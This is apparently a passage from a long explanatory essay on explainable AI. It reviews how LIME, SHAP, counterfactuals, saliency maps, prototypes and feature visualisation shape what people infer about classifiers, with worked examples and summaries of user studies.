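When a pattern has exceptions, explaining can make learning harder. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked 240 people to sort ten vehicles into two types, one suited to cold climates and the other to hot ones, and gave them the correct answer after each attempt. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so participants could get every answer right by memorising the colours. For half the participants, two of the ten vehicles broke the climate pattern in each round.

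Participants repeated the task until they sorted all ten vehicles correctly or finished 15 rounds. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained the answers never completed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned more about climate and less about the colours. When the pattern had no exceptions, they learned slightly faster than the others, though the difference could have been due to chance.

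In a second experiment, 164 people judged which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted giving, but for some participants each pattern had two exceptions. One group explained the behaviour during the task, while the comparison group knew they would have to explain it later, so both had reason to expect that an explanation existed. Explaining during the task again led to more errors when there were exceptions. Participants still made errors on the exceptions in the fifth and last round, although they had seen the correct answers every time.

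Someone studying the watermark classifier is in a similar position. The breast rule fits 996 of the 1,000 bird photographs, whereas the climate pattern fitted only eight of ten vehicles, so a person looking for a broad pattern has even more reason to settle for the breast rule. Seeing a few contrary outputs may not change their mind. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect a simplified understanding from contrary evidence.

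But the vehicles that broke the pattern had nothing useful in common. The four exceptional bird pictures all have a watermark, so explaining them could lead to a better rule. In Williams and Lombrozo's second experiment, some participants explained two robots that broke the body-shape pattern, and others explained two that fitted it. Those who explained the exceptions classified new robots more accurately, although they were not reliably more likely to report the foot rule. Merely thinking aloud about the exceptions helped little, since only 8 of the 60 people who did so found the rule. To help users notice a shortcut, developers could ask them to explain outputs they find surprising.

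### Expecting the model to agree

When people don't know how a model will label something, they often assume it will choose the label they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, call this belief projection. They showed people photographs and asked which of two labels ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had given each one. In one case, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a barn as "flagpole".

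The classifier mislabelled two thirds of the photographs, so someone who knew every correct label and always expected the classifier to give it would correctly predict only a third of its outputs. The table compares this imaginary person with participants who saw no explanation and with participants who saw example photographs and heat maps.

| | Correct predictions when the classifier was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
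|---|---|---|---|
| Complete belief projection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Examples and heat maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people behaved rather like the label-knower, who predicts a classifier's output by naming the bird. This tendency was stronger for familiar categories, where people were better at predicting the classifier's correct labels and worse at predicting its mistakes. They may have thought that the classifier sees pictures as they do, or just that it is usually accurate. Either belief would lead someone who recognises a barn to predict "barn".

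Yang and colleagues tried to correct these expectations with Bayesian teaching, a method of choosing examples by simulating what a learner would conclude from them. Let x be the photograph, y the classifier's label for it, and T a set of labelled examples. The probability of choosing T is

P(T | x, y) ∝ L(y | x, T)

where L is the probability that the simulated learner gives x the label y after studying T. In the experiment the simulated learner was a modified version of ResNet-50, and participants saw two examples of each category.

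The same idea can be used to teach a general rule. Suppose a learner has seen the watermark classifier's labels for an unmarked robin and an unmarked blackbird. Four rules about the breast and the watermark still fit those labels, as the section on examples showed. The learner expects the classifier to look at birds as people do, so they give an 85% probability to the rule that only the breast matters and 5% to each of the other three. One of those three is the correct rule, that either the breast or the watermark is enough. The teacher can show one more labelled picture, and by Bayes' rule the learner drops the rules that conflict with its label and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

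| Next picture, labelled "robin" | Rules that remain | Belief in the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Another unmarked robin | 4 | 5% |
| Watermarked robin with a visible breast | 2 | 5.6% |
| Watermarked blackbird | 2 | 50% |

For the blackbird, the calculation is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 50%. Each watermarked picture eliminates two rules, but only the blackbird eliminates the one the learner favoured. A teacher that ignored the learner's expectations would have no reason to prefer the blackbird.

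In the experiment, the carefully chosen examples did little to correct belief projection. Compared with randomly chosen examples, they improved predictions when the classifier was right but not reliably when it was wrong. The heat maps did more, making people better at predicting mistakes and worse at predicting correct labels. (The algorithm made these maps by treating pixels as small examples.)

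Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Examples and heat maps together raised prediction accuracy by 11.4 points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points when it was right. If these differences stayed the same elsewhere, the explanations would improve predictions overall only for classifiers that are wrong more than about 36% of the time.

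The experiment also provides little evidence about unseen inputs. Participants saw an explanation of each photograph whose label they had to predict, a design that Hase and Bansal had criticised. The algorithm needed that label to produce the explanation. Participants evidently got some information from the explanations, but nobody tested whether they could predict labels for photographs without explanations.

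### How people read a heat map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a formula for what people conclude from a heat map. On their theory, people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label. If e is the map and c a label, then for a given picture

P(c | e) = p(e | c) P(c) / Σ p(e | c′) P(c′)

where P(c) is how likely the person thought the label was before seeing the map, and the sum covers all the possible labels c′. The term p(e | c) is proportional to exp[−λ(1 − s)], where s is the similarity between the map and the person's own map for that label, and λ controls how quickly the term falls as the maps become less alike.

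Suppose someone looks at the barn and gives "barn" a probability of 80% and "flagpole" 20%. The heat map marks the weathervane on the roof. Its similarity to the map they would have drawn is 0.3 for "barn" and 0.8 for "flagpole". If λ is 4, seeing the heat map multiplies the odds of "flagpole" over "barn" by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. The probability of "flagpole" rises to about 65%, and the person correctly predicts the classifier's mistake.

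The watermarked blackbird is harder because the heat map marks the corner with the watermark, which the viewer would not have marked for either "blackbird" or "robin". If the map is equally unlike their own maps for the two labels, the formula leaves their belief unchanged. A real viewer might suspect from such a strange map that something had gone wrong, but would still have to work out which label the watermark favours.

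To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked some people to mark the important regions of 89 photographs and others to predict ResNet-50's labels. Without heat maps, people expected the classifier to be correct 73% of the time, but it was right about only 30 of the 89 photographs. Heat maps improved predictions by 8 percentage points on average but made them worse for 33 photographs. The theory's forecasts of people's accuracy on each photograph correlated strongly with the results (0.86). Part of that correlation probably comes from P(c), which the researchers measured from the predictions of people who saw no heat maps.

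The theory may also explain why heat maps sometimes increase people's confidence in a classifier and sometimes reduce it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments on saliency maps, reports that people tend to infer that an AI system is correct when the map highlights informative areas. In the barn example, the map highlighted an area that people would not have chosen for the correct label, so it made that label seem less likely. In both cases, people judge the classifier by whether the map highlights the areas they would look at themselves.

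### Generalising from a model's answers

People also generalise from a model's outputs when they are given no explanation. A large language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so its users often decide what to use it for after seeing only a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make this judgement.

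Let f be a language model and x a question. Before seeing any answers, a person believes with probability b(x | f) that the model will answer x correctly. After seeing its answer to another question, x′, they revise this to b(x | x′, f). Vafa and colleagues call b(x | x′, f) the human generalization function. The change in belief is

Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements in an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and then revised their estimate if they wished. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where it would.

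People's judgements were fairly predictable. When only one of two pairs of questions had changed people's estimates, BERT could identify it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a correct one. People also seem to expect a model that fails an easy question to fail a harder one.

These expectations would be reasonable about a person but can be wrong about a language model. For example, Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a player held after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. It also correctly answered a question about saving and spending but got a separate sum wrong. Respondents who saw the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

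Because of such mistakes, a more capable model can do worse in use. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let h(x | f) be the share of its use that people devote to question x. Its accuracy in use is then

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

An ordinary benchmark uses the same mix of questions for every model, but here the mix depends on what people believe about each model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can answer only arithmetic questions, and another that can answer arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions but not single-variable calculus questions. On a test with equal numbers of all three, the first scores 33% and the second 67%. Now suppose users correctly limit the first model to arithmetic, but assume the second can do all three and use it equally for each. The first model is then always right and the second is right only two thirds of the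 time, although the second can answer everything the first can.

A test of whether this happens with real models compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight language models. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for someone willing to use a model when they are at least 50% confident in it, but the worst (0.379) for someone who requires 99% confidence.

The second result is weak evidence that people are worse at predicting failures for GPT-4 than for the other models, because the best score at 99% was only 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the models got wrong. Scores this low mean that people would have given those questions roughly a 60% chance of a correct answer, whichever model they were judging. People seem to be bad at telling where any of these models will fail. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the beliefs were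 BERT's estimates for pairs of questions, not the beliefs of people who had used each model for a while.

The respondents saw answers without explanations. An explanation might have helped them if it had shown the limits of a model's abilities, for example that it could not do single-variable calculus. But a convincing explanation of one correct answer could have made them more confident about questions the model would fail. Vafa and colleagues leave the effect of explanations to future research.

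### Feeling sure

People can feel that they understand a model even when they cannot predict what it will do. Psychologists call a similar overconfidence about everyday objects the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people thought they knew how things like bicycles and zips worked until they had to explain them in detail. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that explanations tend to increase people's sense of understanding, while their effects on measured understanding are mixed.

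An explanation can mislead people because it is easy to follow. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation and tested people on what each one contained and what it left unspecified. People understood the contents of the kinds they found easy, but did badly on the information those kinds left unspecified. With only four kinds compared, other differences between them could explain this result. Still, it suggests that testing people only on what an explanation contains could miss the mistakes they make when they go beyond it.

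Counterfactual explanations seem especially easy to generalise from too far. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that they often apply to only one input, although people tend to generalise from them to others. They can also change what people believe about the world. In two experiments on predicted salaries, *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* found that seeing a counterfactual explanation raised people's estimates of how far the factors in it caused salaries, while seeing only the prediction did not. The explanation described how the prediction would change, and people seem to have assumed that a real salary would change in the same way.

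Asking people to explain a model in their own words might reduce their overconfidence, as it did with bicycles and zips. But the vehicle experiment suggests it could also strengthen their belief in a rule that has exceptions. A simulation test that shows them the correct answers afterwards may work better, provided it includes inputs on which their rule fails.

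## What explanations of single predictions allow people to infer

Whether people can safely extend an explanation to other inputs depends partly on what the method computed. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods can all explain the same refused loan, but each supports different predictions about other applicants.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), two years before they proposed Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula g to the outputs of a model f on thousands of altered copies of an input x. It makes each copy by removing random parts of x that people can recognise, such as words in a review or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.

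If D(x, z) is the distance between the original and a copy z, the copy's weight in this fit is

πₓ(z) = exp[−D(x, z)² / σ²]

where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME looks for the formula that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where z′ records which parts the copy still has. The sum is large if the formula disagrees with the model on nearby copies, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear formulas with a limited number of features, often ten. LIME selects that many parts and then finds their weights by least squares.

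If an explanation of the prediction for one review gives the word "excellent" a weight of 0.2, keeping that word raises the model's output by about 0.2 in copies of the review that are missing a few other words. To apply the weight to another review, a person has to assume that "excellent" has a similar effect there.

The weights also depend on σ. Suppose a model forecasts a greenhouse's tomato crop from the temperature, and someone wants an explanation of its forecast for 24°C. Because the input is a number, the same procedure can vary its value instead of removing a part. The table shows the weights of five temperatures under a narrow and a wide setting of σ.

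| Temperature | Model's forecast | Weight if σ = 3 | Weight if σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14°C | 40 kg | 0.00001 | 0.78 |
| 23°C | 57 kg | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 24°C | 60 kg | 1 | 1 |
| 25°C | 63 kg | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 34°C | 10 kg | 0.00001 | 0.78 |

The best straight line rises by 3 kg per degree with the narrow setting and falls by 1.4 kg per degree with the wide one. The narrow line is accurate for small changes, but someone who extended it to 34°C would expect about 90 kg when the model forecasts 10 kg. The wide line shows the forecast falling when the temperature rises slightly, but the model's forecast actually rises.

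*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) plots a similar case, in which lines fitted around the same point slope in opposite directions depending on the range they cover. Wachter and colleagues compare this to asking a stranger the way north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip, but the best road for a longer one may start in another direction.

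People who see only the weights therefore have to guess how widely they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well LIME's formula fits the altered copies, which LIME can estimate. That would help, but a good fit to copies of one input is not evidence about other inputs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process introduces uncertainty, so the weights may be less reliable than they look.

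The choice of parts also limits what LIME can describe. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Removing patches cannot explain this label, because the sepia tone is in every patch.

LIME is often good at finding the features that matter for one prediction. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that used at most ten features per input, it recovered over 90% of those features on average. A person who knows which features mattered still has to work out how the model uses them on other inputs.

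### SHAP

SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for an input and its average output, and divides that difference among the input's features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based the method on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. SHAP starts with no known features and adds them one at a time, recording how much each addition changes the average. Because the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every order. With M features, the score of feature i is

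φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scores meet three conditions they consider desirable. One is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

These conditions do not make a score transferable. For example, a film-review model might look only for the words "not" and "bad", in a collection where equal numbers of reviews contain both words, only "not", only "bad", or neither.

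| Words in the review | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" only | 0 |
| "bad" only | −4 |
| Both | +4 |

The average output is 0. Suppose SHAP explains a review that contains both words. Restricting the average to reviews with "bad" leaves it at 0, because −4 and +4 cancel out. Restricting it to reviews with "not" gives 2, and also requiring "bad" raises it to 4. The score for "bad" is the average of the two changes it makes, 0 and 2, which is 1. By the same method, "not" gets 3.

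In a review that contains only "bad", "bad" scores −1 and the absence of "not" scores −3. Someone who learned from the first review that "bad" counts slightly in a film's favour would be very wrong about the second. Both scores for "bad" are correct, but its effect depends on whether "not" is also present, and a single score can't show that.

People cannot even tell from the scores how deleting a word from the same review would change the output. Deleting "bad" from the first review would lower the output by 4, although the word's score is only 1. People who read a SHAP score as the effect of removing a feature are therefore misreading it.

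The scores also depend on the collection used to calculate the averages. If only a tenth of reviews contained "not", and half contained "bad" as before, the score for "bad" in the first review would drop from 1 to 0.2, with no change to the model.

SHAP has an advantage when the features have names, because it can give a score to a feature that is absent. In the example of the unmarked robin and the watermark classifier, 18% of pictures in the collection might show the breast and 4% might have the watermark. If SHAP treats the two features as independent, it gives the visible breast 2 × (1 − 0.18) = 1.64 points and the missing watermark 3 × (0 − 0.04) = −0.12 points. A heat map of the same photograph contained no sign that watermarks mattered.

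A viewer who also knew that the classifier simply adds up its features could use the −0.12 to work out that a watermark is worth 3 points. A viewer who didn't know this could not rule out an interaction like the one between "not" and "bad". The person has to know already that the model is simple, as Günther and colleagues' 2025 proof also implies.

### Counterfactual explanations

In Wachter and colleagues' example of a counterfactual explanation, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

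Their method searches for an altered input x′ that produces the desired output y′ and stays close to the original. It minimises

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

and increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature usually varies, the median absolute deviation (MAD), and adding up the results:

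d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which are easier to understand. The choice of distance also affects what the applicant learns. Suppose the lender's model approves anyone whose income plus three times their savings comes to at least £45,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and no savings could qualify with £15,000 more income or £5,000 in savings. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for savings, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 1.5 and 2.5, so the explanation mentions only income. If the MAD for savings were £5,000, the second distance would be 1, and the explanation would mention only savings.

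The explanation about income gives one point at which the decision changes. A model that ignored savings and approved everyone who earned at least £45,000 would produce the same explanation, but it would treat other applicants differently:

| Income | Savings | Model that counts savings | Model that ignores savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £0 | refuse | refuse |
| £45,000 | £0 | approve | approve |
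| £40,000 | £2,000 | approve | refuse |
| £30,000 | £5,000 | approve | refuse |

A person would generally need two such points to determine a straight boundary between approvals and refusals when there are two features, and n points when there are n. If the boundary can bend, no fixed number of points is enough. Even the original applicant can't be certain that £50,000 would lead to approval, though they may reasonably assume lenders do not penalise higher incomes.

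Wachter and colleagues' results show how one person's explanation can mislead another. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they then computed a counterfactual, a set of changes to these inputs that would have led the network to predict an average grade. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score, while those for the two Black students changed both the exam score and race. Someone who saw only a white student's explanation might conclude that the network ignored race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

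They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would reveal more of the decision boundary, but they think finding systematic bias requires statistics about many decisions.

### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are the best-known explanations of single predictions for photographs. The simplest use the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed very slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the picture, and the integrated gradients method adds them up along a path from a blank image to the picture.

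Mann argues that saliency maps mark regions rather than features and do not state their scope. A viewer who sees a marked breast still has to guess whether its colour, shape or texture matters, and in which other pictures it matters. Because the maps assign scores to pixels, they also cannot show that a classifier responds to the contrast or brightness of the whole image.

Mann does not consider this a failure of the maps, because their designers intended them to explain single predictions. But people may still hope to learn something about other pictures from them. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do learn this from the maps.

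The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a neural network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's outputs. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected it in three where there was none. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, and half saw the network's numerical scores. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to judge, which could have revealed the answer. Participants earned £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

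People who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14. The numerical scores made no reliable difference.

Participants correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's outputs when it correctly detected the animal, but only 46.9% when it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, participants overestimated how often the network would be right. It was right on six of the 14 photographs, but they predicted a correct output 67.3% of the time. Someone who always answered that the network would detect the animal would have been right on ten photographs, or 71%, although participants had no way of knowing this.

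The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network responded to. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the features listed were ones a map could mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among people who saw no maps. Those without maps mentioned the background and colour more often.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing features helped so little with prediction. A horse's legs look different in a new photograph, and a map does not show how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden, or whether a visible tail would compensate. Maps of missed animals were especially unhelpful because they usually highlighted very little. A map also cannot show that a horse's head is missing from a picture, which a person can easily point out.

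The study covered only two animals, one network and one type of map, and it left out photographs where the network correctly detected nothing. Other combinations might give larger gains. The study's main advantage is that it compared people's predictions about new photographs with those of a group that saw no maps, which earlier work on image explanations had rarely done.

### The husky and the wolf

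The best-known evidence that explanations of single predictions can reveal a general rule comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf and no husky had snow in the background. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

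In "Why Should I Trust You?", 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions and answered again.

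| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This large change shows that people can learn about a classifier's general behaviour from explanations of single predictions. The study had no control group, so some students might have spotted the snow just by looking at the pictures a second time. The students also did not have to predict labels for new photographs.

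Generalising was unusually easy in this experiment because the classifier followed nearly the same rule everywhere, so an explanation that was right about one photograph was also a good guide to the rest. The horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied had four strategies, and ten explanations of its outputs might have suggested four different rules. Snow is also easy to recognise in a new picture, whatever its shape or position, and once LIME had marked it in several photographs, the students could tell which feature of the marked patches mattered.

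The choice of photographs also helped, because the ten pictures included both wolves and huskies with and without snow. Anyone who thought of comparing the animal with the background could have found the rule from the labels alone, as with the four combinations of breast and watermark. This may be why 12 students mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. The others got the idea of looking at the background from LIME, and the two mistakes then confirmed it.

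Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations of a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on posts from the same source, but its explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on religious and atheist websites. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites.

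People without machine learning expertise compared explanations from the two versions and were good at choosing the version that would do better on the websites. As with the snow, they could easily recognise the misleading feature and see why it would not help elsewhere. Alqaraawi and colleagues object that no group made the choice without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

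### When nobody knows what to look for

A developer checking a real classifier may face a less obvious shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some networks, they added a misleading signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class of training images.

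To check that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the signal, and as normal if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% moved.

They then compared the networks' saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the signal. A score of 1 means that two maps look identical, and Adebayo and colleagues treat scores above 0.75 as high. These are the results for dog pictures with the tag:

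| Type of map | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they marked it almost as strongly when the network ignored it. The gradient maps of the normal network were even slightly closer to the ideal. A viewer who saw the tag marked could therefore not conclude that the network depended on it. For bone age, most methods showed a clearer difference between the two networks. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the maps, even for someone who knew to look for it. Mann cites other experiments in which some maps were not sensitive enough to the classifier's behaviour.

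For pictures without the signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from the two kinds of network and concluded that the maps would not alert a developer to an unknown tag. Their numbers are inconclusive, since most of the maps differed noticeably between the networks. But a developer usually has only one network and so cannot make this comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some methods may work even when the shortcut is unknown, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation distinguish networks with a shortcut from those without one. People still have to notice the necessary information, even if an explanation contains it.

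Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on a misleading signal.

Among participants who did not know about possible signals, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. These were SmoothGrad, a ranking of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a measure of the classifier's sensitivity to concepts that a person had chosen in advance. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who knew about possible signals, only the concept method lowered the median to 2.

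These results do not contradict the husky experiment, because LIME was not among the methods tested and recommending a classifier is a different task from naming a suspicious feature. Both experiments are several years old, but Delzer and Bender still warned in 2026 that heat maps can miss a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that developers who suspect a visible signal compute saliency maps for images that contain it. But counting how many labels change when the signal is present, as they did to check the networks, is simpler and more reliable, and it doesn't require saliency maps.

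## Methods that try to show what a model responds to across a class

A developer who has no particular shortcut in mind needs a method that describes how the model treats the whole class. Some methods attempt this with pictures that represent the class, leaving the viewer to work out which features matter. Others name the features or state rules about them.

### Prototypes and criticisms

The simplest way to describe a class is to show a few typical members, or prototypes. MMD-critic, which Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo introduced in 2016, looks for a small set of prototypes that resembles the whole collection as closely as possible. Its measure of resemblance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(x, x′) be a number that is higher the more similar two images are. If x and x′ come from the collection and z and z′ are prototypes, then

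MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 mean k(x, z) + mean k(z, z′)

The method adds prototypes one at a time, choosing whichever image lowers this value most.

Prototypes can hide unusual members of a class, so MMD-critic also shows criticisms, which are images that the prototypes represent badly. For each image x it calculates

w(x) = mean k(x, x′) − mean k(x, z)

where the first mean covers the collection and the second covers the prototypes. It picks images for which w(x) is far from zero, and prefers ones that differ from each other.

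Suppose the watermark classifier labels 100 photographs "robin". Seventy show the bird from the front and 20 from the side, all with the breast visible. The other ten show it from behind and got the label because of a watermark. Let k be 1 for two photographs with the same view and 0 otherwise. The best set of four prototypes then has three front views and one side view.

| View | Share of photographs | Share of prototypes | w |
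|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 70% | 75% | −0.05 |
| Side | 20% | 25% | −0.05 |
| Behind | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |

The first criticism is therefore a robin seen from behind. A viewer who wonders how the classifier recognised this bird may notice the watermark, but may also conclude that the classifier identifies robins by their brown backs. Mann objects that prototypes give viewers little help in finding the relevant features, so viewers fall back on what they know about birds.

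The choice of prototypes also depends on k. If k compares the overall appearance of two pictures, a small watermark will hardly change its value. Unless k uses the classifier's internal workings, the classifier influences the choice only through its labels, so two classifiers that gave the same labels for different reasons would get the same prototypes.

### Images that most activate a unit

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the previous layer. Many image networks apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, and the resulting grid of activations is called a feature map. The last layer has one unit for each label, and that unit's activation is the label's score.

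To find out what a unit or feature map responds to, researchers can run the network on a large collection of images and look at the ones that activate it most. The selection depends on what the network computes, so it can reveal things that prototypes miss.

They are also extreme. In the collection of 1,000 bird photographs from the Anchors example, the watermark classifier labels 184 pictures "robin". The 36 that have both an orange-red breast and a watermark get the highest possible score of 5, so the nine highest-scoring pictures would all be watermarked robins. Nine labelled pictures drawn at random would include only about two with a watermark, so someone who saw the top nine instead would have a good chance of noticing it. But the viewer could not tell whether one cue alone is enough for the label, and might not guess that 78% of the labelled pictures have no watermark.

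### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation generates an image instead of choosing one. It usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation. If a(x) is the activation for image x, the method looks for the image that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply. λ sets the weight of this penalty. At each step, the method calculates the gradient of the whole expression and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the expression's value.

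Without a regulariser, the result tends to look like noise, because patterns people cannot recognise can raise the activation too. Some versions shift or rotate the image slightly between steps, which favours patterns that still raise the activation after small movements. Weak constraints tend to produce surreal images with several distorted, partial birds. Stronger constraints produce a more natural bird but can add features that usually accompany it. A regulariser that favours realistic pictures might add a branch under a robin even if the classifier ignores branches.

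Mann ranks feature visualisation above the other image methods because it comes closest to producing exemplars. Prototypes represent typical members of a class but contain many inert features, and a saliency map explains only one image. An image generated to maximise the score for "robin" leaves out most inert features and, according to Mann, represents typical robins.

The last claim is doubtful, because an image with the highest possible score isn't necessarily typical. For the watermark classifier, such an image would show both the breast and the watermark, which appear together in only a fifth of the images with the label.

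### Synthetic images compared with photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that people learned more from photographs than from synthetic images. They studied feature maps in Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image network trained on ImageNet. If inert features were the main obstacle, people should have learned more from the synthetic images.

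In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very little. The references were either synthetic images or photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activated it. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right.

| Participants and reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
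|---|---|---|
| 10 people, nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| 23 people, nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people, one strongest | 65% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants in the first experiment who saw no references did little better. Synthetic images therefore helped people, but photographs helped them more. With photographs, people also gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Photographs remained better even for feature maps whose synthetic images researchers had chosen as especially clear.

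Photographs may have done well because nine of them rarely share the same irrelevant details. If one shows a striped cat on a sofa and another a zebra in grass, the viewer can ignore the sofa and the grass. This would explain why additional references raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs but only 7 with synthetic images. But photographs also did better when participants saw just one, so variety cannot be the whole explanation. People may find it easier to compare a photograph with another photograph.

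Borowski and colleagues consider whether this gave photographs an unfair advantage. They reply that people explain a network mainly to understand how it treats natural images. That is a good reply if the aim is to predict its behaviour on photographs.

Mann's ranking, however, concerns target classes, whereas the participants judged feature maps inside the network, so the experiment does not refute it. An image generated for the label "robin" comes with a word viewers already understand, which a feature map lacks. That word could help them make sense of a strange picture. It would also make the test harder to interpret, because people could often pick the right photograph just by recognising a robin.

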